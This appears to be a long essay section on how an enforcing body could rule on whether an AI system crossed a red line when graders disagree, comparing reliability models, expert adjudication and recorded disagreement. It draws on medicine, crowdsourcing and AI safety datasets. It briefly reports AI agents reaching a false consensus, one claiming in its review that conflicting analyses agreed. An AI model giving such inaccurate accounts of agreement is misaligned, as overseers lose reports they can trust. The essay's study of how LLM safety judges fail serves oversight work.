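A finding usually concerns one item, and nine graders' votes on one transcript are too few to estimate the model's 19 unknowns, which include the graders' error rates. The body must therefore get those rates from other data, so a case about one developer's system depends on how the graders voted on other developers' systems.

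Past items may contain few breaches, which makes a grader's sensitivity hard to estimate precisely. Suppose the body measures one grader's error rates on 1,000 responses with known answers, 50 of them breaches. If the measured specificity is 0.9, its 95% confidence interval is about 0.88 to 0.92. If the measured sensitivity is 0.8, its interval is about 0.67 to 0.89. If there were only 10 breaches and the grader caught 8, the interval for sensitivity would be about 0.49 to 0.94.

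This uncertainty has a large effect on a close vote. If all nine graders have a sensitivity of 0.67, a 5 to 4 vote implies a 93% chance of a breach. If they all have a sensitivity of 0.89, the chance is 40%. Higher sensitivity lowers the chance because four graders are less likely to have missed a real breach. When the body measures each grader separately, some of the errors in the nine estimates will cancel out. They won't cancel if the past items were all easier than the present one, since every grader will then look better than they are.

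The prior can also be hard to estimate. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, treat it as easy to estimate from data and regard independence as the only truly restrictive assumption. That seems right for a company sorting a million responses. But an enforcing body may see only a few items a year, and they reach it by different routes, so the share of breaches among past items is a poor guide to whether the next one is a breach.

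### Error rates on a different system

Even well-measured error rates may not apply to the system accused of harm. Ameur and colleagues studied LLM judges that decide whether an AI agent completed its task. Researchers often measure a judge's sensitivity *s* and specificity *c* once, then use them to correct the success rates of other agents with the formula (*f* + *c* − 1)/(*s* + *c* − 1), where *f* is the share of episodes that the judge approved. If the judge finds long logs harder than short ones, and the new agent produces long logs, the corrected rate will be wrong.

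An earlier analysis, which Ameur and colleagues cite but did not rerun, suggests the effect can be very large. Three judges had sensitivities of 0.84 to 0.88 on the shortest third of agents' logs and 0.18 to 0.48 on the longest third. Length may not be the cause, since long logs probably come from harder tasks.

The same formula could estimate how often a system crosses a red line. Suppose 10% of a system's long transcripts contain a breach, and a judge has a specificity of 0.9 and a true sensitivity of 0.36 on them. The judge will flag 12.6% of the transcripts. A body that assumes a sensitivity of 0.88, the figure for short transcripts, will calculate a breach rate of about 3%. It will also give too much weight to a vote of "no breach" on a single long transcript, dividing the odds of a breach by 7.5 when it should divide them by only 1.4.

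In a partly simulated test with four agents, Ameur and colleagues found that the standard correction was off by as much as 0.245 and never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 attempts. Polling the same judge more often makes the result worse on any kind of log that the judge usually gets wrong, so it is not a reliable fix in general. A red-line case is especially prone to this problem because the accused system may be new, and its agents' logs may be longer than any in the calibration data.

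### How the weights look to a developer

A developer may find it hard to accept a breach finding when two of the three graders cleared its system. The objection is stronger if the weights came from unlabelled votes, because those weights reflect agreement with other graders and shift as new votes come in. New votes about a competitor's chatbot could reverse an old finding about the developer's own. Graders who often dissent also lose weight, whether or not they were right. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that such models could obscure genuine minority perspectives, and a model that assumes one true answer per item can only record a difference in values as a grader's error.

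Testing the graders on items with known answers would solve much of this problem. The body can mix these calibration items into the graders' ordinary work, so that nobody knows which votes count towards the test, and can include as many breaches as it likes. If each grader sees 200 breaches and catches 160, the confidence interval for sensitivity narrows to between 0.74 and 0.85. The 5 to 4 vote then gives a probability of breach of 64% to 89%, compared with 40% to 93% for 50 breaches.

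This remedy is weak because the cases with known answers are mostly clear ones. A grader may score 0.95 on obvious breaches but do little better than chance on an answer that covers about half of what a novice would be missing, and answers like that split a panel 5 to 4. For the weapons rule, a collection of several hundred real breaches would also be dangerous to keep, and few people could safely have access to it.

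A small test can still be useful if the body combines it with a larger set that only an LLM judge has labelled. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses a small human-labelled set to calculate a plausible range for a judge's error rates, then chooses the values within that range that best fit both sets. This reduced the squared error in a system's estimated failure rate by up to about 9% compared with other methods, and by up to about 30% when the researchers treated confident and unconfident judgments separately. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce. The method estimates how often a system fails, so it would help the body more with choosing a prior than with interpreting a particular vote.

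For unfamiliar systems, Ameur and colleagues recommend having people label a random sample of the new agent's episodes. In their four-agent test, this cut the largest bias from 0.245 to less than 0.003. An enforcing body could do the same with the accused system's transcripts and learn a good deal about its graders' specificity. It would learn less about their sensitivity, because a random sample of most systems' transcripts will contain hardly any breaches.

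Publishing the graders' error rates before a case begins would answer part of the complaint about arbitrary weights. Every grader would have taken the same test, later votes could not change the weights, and the developer could check the result with a calculator. The developer could still argue, and might well be right, that the test items were unlike its own transcript.

The body can allow for that by reporting a range. Ameur and colleagues give an example in which calibration data covered only 80% of an agent's episodes. Extrapolating from the covered episodes gave a success rate of 0.431, when the true rate was 0.525. Allowing the uncovered episodes to be anything from all failures to all successes gave a wide range, 0.445 to 0.645, that included the true rate. For a finding, the body would repeat the calculation with every plausible prior and set of error rates. If the whole range falls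 on one side of the body's threshold, disputing the weights would not change the finding. But if one strong grader votes for breach, two weak ones vote against, and the prior could be anywhere from 5% to 50%, the probability of breach ranges from 31% to 89%, and the body will need something other than the votes to decide whether there was a breach.

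## The case for expert adjudication

A vote records what a grader concluded but not why. Of the nine graders who split 5 to 4 over the weapons transcript, the four who voted no breach may all have missed the one sentence that matters, and might change their minds if one of the other five pointed it out. Or a microbiologist among the four might show the five that the passage that alarmed them is standard textbook material. Majority vote and reliability models both discard this kind of information, but adjudication uses it by sending the split item to a discussion or a senior expert.

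Counting votes can miss breaches that a discussion could catch. Suppose a breach depends on one passage that is easy to miss but obvious once somebody points to it, and each of nine graders independently has a 30% chance of noticing it. A majority will notice it only 10% of the time, but at least one grader will notice it 96% of the time, so a discussion could catch nearly all of these breaches. This depends heavily on graders recognising the passage once they see it. They might not, and a persuasive grader might also convince the others of a danger that isn't there.

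### How adjudication works

The cheapest procedure is to have two graders judge each item separately and a senior referee decide when they disagree. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a test of how well AI answers questions about cancer patients' records, one senior haematologist adjudicated every question on which two annotators disagreed or only one answered. The researchers excluded any question on which the haematologist abstained, which an enforcing body could not do. When a referee breaks a tie, the finding is one person's judgment, because the two graders' votes cancel out.

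Another option is for three or more graders to judge the item separately, then meet and discuss their reasons until they all agree. Some panels will never agree, so the procedure needs a fallback, such as letting the chair decide.

In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed during the Cold War, the experts never meet. Each one sends a judgment and the reasons for it to a facilitator, who circulates an anonymous summary and asks everyone to reconsider. This continues for a fixed number of rounds or until the experts agree unanimously. The facilitator also removes comments that seem irrelevant, which is risky if a single overlooked fact could decide the case. *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) describes a procedure that kept the anonymity and the rounds but let everyone see every comment.

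Structured adjudication also makes graders tie their reasons to the rule. *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019) tested it on sleep recordings, in which technologists classify each 30-second window as one of five sleep stages. The researchers rewrote the official guidelines as 36 rules of the form "if A and B are present, classify as X". Three experts first classified every window alone. Then they took turns reviewing the windows they disagreed on, reading each other's reasons under pseudonyms, and voting again. With each new vote, the expert had to cite a rule and rate how clearly the recording met each of its conditions.

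An enforcing body could also have graders judge each element of a red line separately, where the elements are the conditions that must all hold for a breach. Graders might have to answer one question about whether the model's instructions would work and another about whether a novice could have found them elsewhere. The body would then know which element they disagreed about.

No adjudication procedure is standard, even in medicine. Kahan, Feagan and Jairath (2017) noted in *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials* that there was little consensus on which is best. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covered 167 datasets for testing AI on eye images, and for about a third of them the developers had not specified how many people graded each image.

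### Evidence from medicine and crowdsourcing

The best-known comparison of adjudication with majority vote is *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017). Three retina specialists graded 1,958 photographs for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. They graded alone, then discussed every photograph on which they differed until they agreed. Of the cases the consensus rated moderate or worse, each specialist working alone had caught 74% to 82%. The majority vote had caught 88%, and the group identified the other 12% only through discussion.

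This majority vote did about as well as Condorcet's theorem predicts, since three graders with those sensitivities and independent errors should catch 87% to 89% of cases by majority. The discussions uncovered problems that a better way of counting votes could not have. Some specialists had mistaken dust on the camera lens for tiny lesions. Some had also used a different definition of a related condition, counting fatty deposits up to twice as far from the centre of the retina as the protocol allowed. The three also worked out more precise boundaries between grades, which settled many of their other disagreements.

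The study's weakness is that it used the specialists' own consensus as the answer key. If one of them talked the others into a mistake, that would count as a success for discussion. They also never discussed photographs all three had agreed on, so any error they shared stayed in the key.

In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) had two separate panels of three radiologists examine the same 1,100 chest X-rays. If discussion helps a panel find the truth, the two panels should agree more often after discussion than before it. The table shows their agreement on a scale similar to kappa. In the "any flag" column, a panel reports a finding if at least one of its three members saw it.

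| Finding | Single readers | Majority votes | Any flag | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Cloudy area in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Discussion clearly beat majority vote on fractures and fluid, but made little difference or did slightly worse on the rest. A fracture, like the decisive passage in a transcript, is easy to overlook but hard to deny once someone points to it. However, the panels agreed just as well on fractures when they skipped the discussion and accepted any one reader's flag. A body worried only about overlooked facts might get much of the benefit of adjudication by requiring fewer votes for a finding, if it could tolerate the extra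 false findings.

The evidence on fluid in the lungs makes a better case for discussion. Radiologists disagreed mainly about how much fluid was enough to count, and treating a case as positive when any one of them flagged it did not help. Graders have a similar problem when they disagree about whether help was "substantial."

A dissenter on one panel measured a patient's heart against the width of the chest and persuaded the others that it was enlarged, which is how adjudication should work. But discussion could also lead panels to opposite answers. In one case, one panel decided that a patient had a collapsed lung, and the other decided that the same patient did not.

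In the sleep study, the three experts initially agreed on 56% of 10,349 windows. After each reviewed the splits in turn, they agreed on 84%. They never resolved 37% of the splits, and the best predictor of failure was disagreement over whether a particular feature, such as slow brain waves, was present in the recording. Differences in the experts' experience were a weaker predictor. A body could therefore use the conditions its graders dispute to help judge whether more discussion is worthwhile.

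None of these medical studies had an independent answer key. Schaekermann and colleagues had one for part of their 2018 experiment, in which crowd workers judged whether a sentence said that a person had lived or died in a place. Workers who discussed their disagreements became more accurate. Those who only saw how the others had voted, or only reconsidered their own answers, did not detectably improve. This is good evidence that exchanging reasons matters. However, the two comparison groups had only 26 and 24 people, and the researchers left out answers that workers changed to "irresolvable". Groups were also more likely to agree on a wrong answer when members thought the question needed expertise, which is a reason to have experts discuss such questions.

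Joaquín Navajas and colleagues found a benefit from small-group discussion in a much larger experiment in 2018. They asked 5,180 people general-knowledge questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is, and then had them agree on answers in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual guesses. This suggests that a body with twenty graders might do better to hold four separate discussions than one large vote. However, the participants were estimating numbers, so it is unclear how far the result applies to yes-or-no judgments.

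### Do expert committees change results?

Drug trials have used adjudication on a large scale for decades. When doctors in a trial report that a patient was hospitalised for heart failure, a committee of outside experts often decides whether the event counts, without knowing which drug the patient took. *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* (Wandel, Desai and colleagues, 2024) reviewed seven trials with 46,691 patients. In each trial, two experts judged every event separately, the committee discussed any disagreement, and the chair broke ties. The committees confirmed 88% to 99% of reported cardiovascular deaths but only 62% to 88% of reported hospitalisations for heart failure. Even so, adjudication hardly changed the estimated effects of the drugs.

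A 2016 Cochrane review by Ndounga Diakou, Trinquart and colleagues, *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment*, also found no difference on average between treatment effects calculated from committees' judgments and those calculated from local doctors' judgments. The review covered 47 trials, and the ratio of the two effects was 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.04), according to *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process*.

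This is a good reason for a drug company to question the expense, but it matters less for an enforcing body. A trial averages over many events, and errors that affect both treatment groups equally tend to cancel out, just as one wrong label barely changes a benchmark score. The committees still overruled the local doctors on 12% to 38% of hospitalisations, and a finding of breach is more like one of those individual decisions than the trial's average.

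The committees may have been wrong to overrule the doctors. Patients whose hospitalisation the committee had rejected were about as likely to die afterwards as those whose hospitalisation was confirmed. Wandel and colleagues point out that a committee with strict criteria may reject an event because the paperwork is incomplete, even without strong reason to think the doctor was wrong. A body that requires complete logs before finding a breach could miss real breaches in the same way, which would benefit developers that keep poor records.

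The Cochrane review suggests that committees may matter most when local doctors know which treatment a patient received, but the bias may be small even then. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* compared local doctors with central reviewers in trials that did not conceal the treatment. It found a slight difference in how long patients went without their cancer progressing, and no evidence of a difference in how many responded to treatment. Still, hiding the developer's name from adjudicators takes little effort and makes sense when some of them may have an interest in the result.

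### Deference, conformity and false consensus

Experts can also change their votes for bad reasons. Before Schaekermann and colleagues built their system for sleep recordings, they watched three technologists discuss cases in person. The discussion sometimes favored the views of the most dominant member or the one who seemed most expert. Perceived experience and skill at arguing still influenced the group when it moved to a video call. If a famous weapons scientist speaks first on a panel of nine, the others may find it hard to say that the scientist missed something.

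People can also conform without pressure from rank. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 people factual questions and let some of them see others' estimates before answering again. The estimates moved closer together without becoming more accurate as a group, and people grew more confident. The participants exchanged numbers but no arguments, so the result fits the finding that crowd workers gained nothing from merely seeing a split.

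Conformity is especially dangerous if the panel then treats the new votes as independent. In the example, nine independent votes for breach would multiply the odds of a breach by more than 100 million. But if the four dissenters simply gave in, the panel has no more evidence than it had at 5 to 4, when the votes multiplied the odds by about 80.

Discussion can also make a group more extreme. People who already lean one way tend to lean further after talking, partly because most of the arguments they hear support the side they started on. Psychologists call this group polarization. It should be less of a problem at 5 to 4 than at 7 to 2, since both sides have several people to argue for them. Schaekermann and colleagues tested whether crowd workers who split 2 to 1 followed the majority, and found that groups were about as likely to do so as not. But the groups that didn't follow the majority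 included those that never agreed, so the majority may still have won most of the cases that groups settled.

A panel may also reach a unanimous answer for conflicting reasons. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) describes three AI agents that discussed a question about skull shape. Two thought a sign meant a bone had rotated to the right, and the third thought it meant the opposite. All three chose the same wrong answer, and one agent wrote in its review that the analyses were consistent. An enforcing body that uses LLM judges could easily take such a result as strong evidence.

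### Safeguards

A private vote before the discussion records what each grader thought before hearing the others, which protects against conformity. If a 5 to 4 vote becomes 9 to 0, the body can see that four graders changed their votes and ask why. A private vote at the end makes it easier for a grader to remain unconvinced and gives graders less opportunity to vote strategically.

Anonymity is the obvious way to reduce deference. Duggan and colleagues hid radiologists' identities for this reason, and the sleep study used pseudonyms for the same purpose. But anonymity also hides relevant expertise. A microbiologist's opinion about whether a laboratory step would work deserves more weight than a lawyer's, and under a pseudonym she has to explain her point well enough to persuade people who don't know her credentials. That is probably good discipline, but some expert judgments are hard to put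 into words.

Written reasons make a false consensus easier to detect. The body could require anyone who switches sides to name the fact or argument that changed their mind, and could keep the original vote of anyone who doesn't. The written record may also help future graders. Schaekermann, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment*, found that ten non-specialist eye-care workers understood diagnoses better after seeing experts' discussions than after only learning which of their labels were wrong.

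The most demanding safeguard is to give the same item and the same written arguments to a fresh panel that doesn't know the first panel's conclusion. If the second panel disagrees, as happened with the collapsed lung, the first consensus may have depended on who was on the panel. A fresh panel doubles the cost, and it won't catch a mistake that every expert in the field makes.

### Expert labels in AI safety

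*Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) tested adjudication on chatbots' answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. Medical professionals, students and AI researchers first checked 1,741 passages for factual errors. Medical experts and professional fact-checkers then reviewed 834 passages, including 402 on which the first annotators had split and 389 that only an LLM judge had flagged. They found errors in most of the 834. A body that adjudicates only when its human graders split would not have reviewed the 389, so it may be worth letting disagreement from an LLM judge trigger a review too.

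When two medical experts adjudicated the same passage, they agreed 81% of the time, but both said "error" so often that chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement. The procedure may have encouraged them to say "error", because first annotators wrote comments only when they found one, so the adjudicators read arguments for an error and none against. An enforcing body should collect written reasons from graders on both sides before it asks anyone to adjudicate.

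Google researchers Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, compared expert and crowd judgments of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The experts were trust-and-safety specialists, who write and oversee a company's safety rules. The crowd, after the researchers removed unreliable raters, was 104 people of varied age, race and education. The crowd's majority disagreed with the experts on 34% of the conversations. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" in 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%.

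If the expert labels are correct, the crowd's majority had a specificity of 0.92 but a sensitivity of only 0.40. More raters would not have fixed this, since there were already over a hundred. A latent-truth model that used only the votes would probably have produced labels close to the crowd's and estimated that the experts flag too much.

Whether the expert labels should count as correct depends on the kind of question. Experts and raters agreed least on breaches of company policy, which is unsurprising because the experts knew the policies better. An expert can also recognise something that many raters miss. When a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied cheerfully, 71% of Black raters but only 44% of White raters called the conversation unsafe. The experts also judged it unsafe.

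Other expert labels are easier to dispute. The experts marked a friendly conversation about Fourth of July fireworks as unsafe because it involved regulated goods, although fireworks rules vary between American states. Wang and colleagues had no information about the experts' backgrounds, and argue that experts and raters have different kinds of expertise. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2024) report in *A Case for Moving Beyond “Gold Data” in AI Safety Evaluation* that Google had one expert label each conversation and five others verify the label. Agreement reached this way is weaker evidence than six matching private votes.

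Experts have a much stronger claim to judge what the answer in the weapons transcript would let a novice do than to judge how much help is "substantial". Laboratory experience helps them assess whether the instructions would work and which steps a beginner would find hard, but not how much added risk of mass death a rule should tolerate. If a body asks its microbiologists only "was this a breach?", they decide both questions at once, and when they disagree, nobody can tell from their verdicts which question divided them.

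## The case for keeping disagreement on the record

When a panel returns a single verdict, nobody outside it can see how close the vote was or what divided the graders. Some researchers would therefore record every vote and pass them all on to whoever uses the result. They think disagreement among careful graders is evidence about the item, the rule and the graders.

### From noise to signal

The view grew out of work on labelling text. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) concluded that "disagreement is not noise but signal". In their experiments, people read a sentence and chose the relation it expressed between two medical terms. Everyone agreed about a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, but people split over one about using DDT, when antibiotics were in short supply, against the insects that spread typhus. The second sentence suggests that antibiotics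 treat typhus but doesn't state it, so the split reflected a real ambiguity in the sentence.

The researchers didn't think all dissent was valuable. Their method, crowd truth, scores the clarity of each sentence and relation, and also scores the workers. A worker who regularly disagrees with the crowd and seldom agrees with anyone else gets a low score. The researchers remove the least clear sentences before scoring workers, so that nobody gets a lower score for being given unclear sentences.

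Aroyo and Welty also found that more detailed guidelines reduced disagreement without improving the labels, because people had to make choices they didn't believe in. A body that hopes to settle everything with a longer rulebook may get the same result. Their claim that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative is much harder to accept for red lines, because whether a set of laboratory instructions works doesn't depend on how many graders think it does.

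Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, defended a more moderate version of this case. She used "human label variation" for plausible differences between labels, which she kept separate from errors such as lapses of attention. She avoided "disagreement" because it implies that two views can't both hold. In practice, she mainly asked researchers to publish each person's label instead of only the combined one. She acknowledged that separating errors from real variation was an open problem.

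Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran pointed out in *Dealing with Disagreements* (2022) that majority votes can be inconsistent even when every grader is consistent. If different people label two posts containing the same phrase, one majority may call it hateful and the other may not. This could be a serious problem for an enforcing body. Suppose 55% of a large pool of graders think that covering half of what a novice is missing counts as substantial help. If the body draws nine graders at random for each case, a majority will find a breach 62% of the time. Two developers whose models gave identical answers would receive opposite findings 47% of the time.

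Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained a language model to predict each grader's label separately, on one hate-speech task and six emotion tasks. It predicted the majority label at least as well as a model trained only on majority labels. The spread of its predicted votes also matched real disagreement among graders better than the usual measures of a model's uncertainty did. An organization with thousands of transcripts could use such predictions to choose which ones people should review.

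*The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers on data labelling by Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), is the most recent statement of the position and the most critical of current practice. They object to statistical models, such as latent-truth models, that treat a person with a different view as a faulty sensor. They also argue that working conditions hide disagreement, because poorly paid workers give the answer they think the client wants and people who check a machine's label tend to confirm it. A body that rewarded graders for agreeing, or showed them an LLM judge's verdict first, would probably record less disagreement than there was.

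### The argument

The case rests on three premises:

1. Graders' disagreements are often systematic. The same people tend to differ in the same way on similar items.
2. The pattern depends on who the graders are and what the item is.
3. A single label presents a contested judgment as a fact, so people and models that see only the label will trust it too much.

If all three are true, discarding the votes loses useful information. The minority may still be wrong, because a grader who misread the instructions will also disagree systematically, in a pattern that depends on who that grader is. The premises support keeping the record, but they don't show how much weight to give a dissent.

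### How much depends on who the grader is

The 350 conversations on which Google's safety experts and a crowd so often disagreed come from DICES, a dataset that Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023, *DICES Dataset*) designed to study differences between groups of raters. They recruited 123 raters from 12 combinations of age group and race or ethnicity, and every rater judged every conversation on 16 safety questions. Projects like this usually collect three to five ratings per conversation. Among the raters the researchers judged reliable, about 60% of overall ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

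Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *A Framework to Assess (Dis)agreement Among Diverse Rater Groups*, tested whether the disagreements follow group lines by dividing the agreement within a group by that group's agreement with everyone else. A ratio above 1 means that members agree with each other more than with outsiders. They then shuffled the raters' demographic details many times to see how often a random group would produce a result that extreme. They found systematic disagreements along demographic lines. However, Aroyo and colleagues note that some traits mattered more than others, and that they couldn't yet separate sincere disagreement from careless rating or badly designed questions.

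A newer study, *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), gives a better idea of how large the effect is. In it, 100 Americans rated how harmful it would be, from 0 to 100, for an AI assistant to answer each of 150 prompts, many deliberately chosen to be borderline. The study also recorded each person's demographics, values, empathy and familiarity with AI. The table shows how much of the variance in ratings different statistical models explained.

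| Information in the model | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Features of the prompt, such as the type of harm | 27.3% |
| Traits of the grader | 2.3% |
| Traits and their interactions with each other | 6.9% |
| Prompt features, traits, and interactions between the two | about 30% |

Most of the 27% probably reflects the fact that some prompts are worse than others, so it doesn't show that content causes twelve times as much disagreement as identity. If everyone gave a bomb request 95 and a cooking question 5, the prompts would explain all the variance in the ratings, even though there would be no disagreement.

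A fairer comparison leaves out the differences between prompts. The researchers' best model of the prompts' text explained 39% of the variance. If that is all the prompts contribute, the other 61% comes from people rating the same prompt differently. Traits would explain about 4% of that 61%, or 11% with their interactions included. Even the 11% may be too high, because with 24 predictors and only 100 people, some predictors could have fit by chance.

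These models are also limited because a person's age and politics stay the same from prompt to prompt. Traits alone can therefore explain why some people give higher ratings overall, but not why two people rank the prompts differently. Adding interactions between traits and prompts barely helped in this study, but a small average effect can still hide large differences on particular items. For example, Black raters were much more likely than White raters to call the DICES conversation about "the lynching tree" unsafe.

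Most of the disagreement therefore remains unexplained, and not all of it is noise. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 prompts and asked it to predict that person's ratings of the other 50. Its predictions were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 25.4 when it was given the group's average ratings instead. People seem to have fairly stable standards that demographic categories mostly fail to capture, although part of the gain could come from learning that someone tends to give high ratings. If a body balanced its panel by age, race and politics, much of the result would still depend on which individuals it picked.

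### Splits near a boundary

Disagreement also depends on which labels an item falls between. In the HateXplain dataset, three people labelled each of about 20,000 social media posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) looked at the 950 test posts on which the three people disagreed. On 42.6% of these, the split was only between "hate speech" and "offensive". If the splits had been spread evenly across the three pairs of labels, at most a third would have been between those two.

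Muhumuza and colleagues think the graders had different thresholds for hate speech. Among pairs who chose different labels, 73% had highlighted substantially overlapping words to explain their choices, and some had highlighted exactly the same words. This makes it unlikely that they were looking at different parts of the post. But the overlap doesn't rule out carelessness, since a careless reader would also highlight a slur, and the researchers acknowledge that three graders per post are too few to separate different thresholds from noise.

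Their study also tests the premise about false confidence. They trained a small language model on the majority labels, and it matched the majority on 80% of unanimous posts but only 58% of split ones. When it was wrong about a post on the boundary between hate speech and offensive speech, its average confidence was still 71%. Training on the full split of labels lowered this to 65%, and predicting each grader's label separately lowered it to 50%. Neither method improved accuracy on the split posts, and the second reduced it to 55%.

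Muhumuza and colleagues scored the models against the majority label, which on a 2 to 1 post would have been different if one of the two had changed their mind. Yet they treat the low accuracy as a failure that only better labelling can fix. Plank had already criticised researchers for testing methods that preserve disagreement against labels that erase it. If nobody knows the right answer for these split posts, a model that expresses more doubt about them is an improvement.

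Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, inferred the unwritten rules behind each DICES rater's votes. They used a language model to mark which features each conversation contained, such as a false factual claim or a chatbot changing the subject. For each rater, they then fitted a short set of rules that predicted "unsafe" whenever certain features appeared together. Comparing these with rules fitted to the expert labels showed where the rater's standard differed from the experts'.

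Some raters misread the task and marked conversations unsafe because the user wrote something harmful, even though the question was about the chatbot's reply. Others thought a chatbot should openly reject a harmful remark instead of changing the subject, but the instructions were unclear on this point. Ratings also differed between groups. When a user claimed that the Earth was flat and the chatbot responded by asking about Mount Everest, millennials were more likely than older raters to call the reply unsafe.

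The method recovered the right rules in a test with two simulated graders, one told to treat weapons as safe and the other told to treat drugs as safe. Its results are less certain with real people, because a rule can predict someone's votes without being their reason for them. It also takes further evidence to tell whether a rule reflects an error or a real difference of standard. Still, a majority vote would have hidden both the plain mistakes and the defensible dissents in the same 350 conversations.

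### Ways to record a split

The simplest way to keep disagreement on the record is to publish the votes. A 5 to 4 vote does not show that 56% of all qualified graders would find a breach, since nine votes are compatible with anything from about 21% to 86%. In one experiment by Aroyo and Welty, the pattern of answers stabilized only with 15 to 20 people per sentence.

Votes also don't record graders' reasons. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, invited 637 people to comment on AI-generated images as they rated them. One prompt had asked for red paint over a sleeping man. Most raters chose "violent", but some wrote that it was only paint, or that people who hadn't seen the prompt would think it was blood. A body could use such comments to decide, for instance, whether its graders should see the prompt. A third of the raters left no comments, so a body that wants reasons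 will have to require them.

A soft label turns the votes into a fraction that a classifier can learn from. For the weapons transcript, the label would be 5/9, or about 0.56, instead of 1. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy −*y* log *p* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*), where *y* is the label and *p* is the classifier's predicted probability of a breach. This is lowest when *p* = *y*, so a label of 5/9 trains the classifier to be unsure about similar answers. The 0.56 is the share of graders who voted for breach, not the probability of a breach, which was 81% under the reliability model.

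Another approach replaces yes or no with ordered levels. In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) started with three safety models that often disagreed about requests and responses involving images. One model gives three possible answers and the others give two, so there are 12 combinations. The researchers sorted these combinations into five levels by how often each one corresponded to an unsafe label in existing datasets. Only unanimous verdicts count as "safe core" or "unsafe core", and the three levels between them hold disputed items.

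People broadly agreed with the order. When shown two items from different levels, they judged the higher-level item riskier 71% of the time, called it a tie 18% of the time, and judged the lower-level item riskier 11% of the time. But the levels mostly measure how sure the three models are that something is unsafe. A possible weapons recipe that the models disagree on would rank below a crude insult that all three flag, so an enforcing body would need a separate scale for severity.

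*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets users choose whose votes count. It uses a model trained to predict how each person in a dataset would rate a new comment. The user specifies a jury, for example six men and six women divided equally among four racial groups. The system repeatedly fills the seats with matching people from the dataset, predicts their ratings, and combines the results into a verdict. When 18 online moderators chose juries to judge whether comments were toxic, their choices changed 14% of the classifications. The share of non-White people on their juries was 2.9 times the share in the original dataset.

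The 14% shows that the choice of jury mattered, but not that the new classifications were better. Gordon and colleagues see this as a reason to make the choice openly, since a standard classifier also has an implicit jury, which nobody chose. Their system can also find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a verdict, which could be a useful check on an enforcing body's panel. The system's own verdicts would be a poor basis for a finding, because a developer could fairly object that it had been judged by the predicted opinions of a jury that somebody had picked.

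### The body must still answer yes or no

If a treaty requires a yes-or-no ruling on whether a model crossed a red line, an enforcing body can't give 0.56 as its answer, so it still has to count the votes, model them or adjudicate. Even Munir and colleagues needed a decision rule to choose papers for their review. A paper went forward if two of three reviewers wanted it, and the team discussed disagreements until they reached consensus.

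Defenders of the position can reply that the body must decide more than the finding. It must choose how confidently to state its conclusion, and the public should know whether the vote was 5 to 4 or 9 to 0. It must also decide what the developer has to do. It might order the model's withdrawal after a 9 to 0 vote, but after a 5 to 4 vote it might restrict the relevant feature until a second panel has looked at the transcript.

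The split may also show that the rule needs rewriting. If all four dissenters in the weapons case wrote that the help wasn't "substantial" because a library has the same information, the body knows which word to define. The new definition would come too late for the developer in that case, who could fairly complain about being punished under an unclear rule. But it would reduce the chance that two later developers get opposite findings for the same answer.

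This is a good reply, but using the split this way has drawbacks. A developer will quote the dissents in its appeal, as the losing side can whenever an official report prints them. If a narrow vote brings a lighter penalty, a grader who thinks there was a breach but dislikes harsh penalties has a reason to vote that there was none. The size of the majority is also a poor guide to how much harm is at stake. A 5 to 4 finding of real help with a biological weapon may call for faster action than a unanimous finding of a minor breach.

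### From offensive content to catastrophic harm

Nearly all of this evidence concerns offensive or sensitive material. In DICES, 22% of the conversations were about race, 14% about politics and 10% about gender. People's reactions are part of what makes such content harmful, whereas they don't affect whether a set of weapons instructions would work. If many members of a group find a remark demeaning, that is good evidence that it is, and a majority from outside the group may not notice.

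People also seem to disagree less about extreme cases. As a check, Li and colleagues included three plainly harmful prompts, such as a request to identify skyscrapers that a car bomb could destroy, and three plainly harmless ones. The harmful prompts received an average rating of 92 out of 100, and the harmless ones 7. This suggests that the public broadly agrees about requests for help with mass violence. But these prompts were chosen to be easy, unlike the answers that tend to split a panel.

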